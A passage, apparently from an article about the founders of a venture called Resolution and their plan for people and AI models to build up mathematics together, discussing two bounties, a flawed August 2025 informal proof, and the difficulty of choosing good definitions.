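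The founders also argue that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments. The first bounty is a reason to doubt this. The August 2025 argument convinced its readers, matched the numerical evidence and changed Wentworth and Lorell's research plans, but it was wrong. An informal proof can still be valuable for its ideas, as long as nobody builds on it before checking it thoroughly.

Resolution's founders plan to begin with people and models taking turns to build up a large body of work, as programmers do with coding agents. They don't expect most of this work to look like searching for a proof of a fixed statement. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they are not confident that automation will succeed in time. The second bounty now requires a similar choice, because its original statement is false and several repairs are possible.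 Someone has to decide which version would be both true and useful before a prover can work on it.
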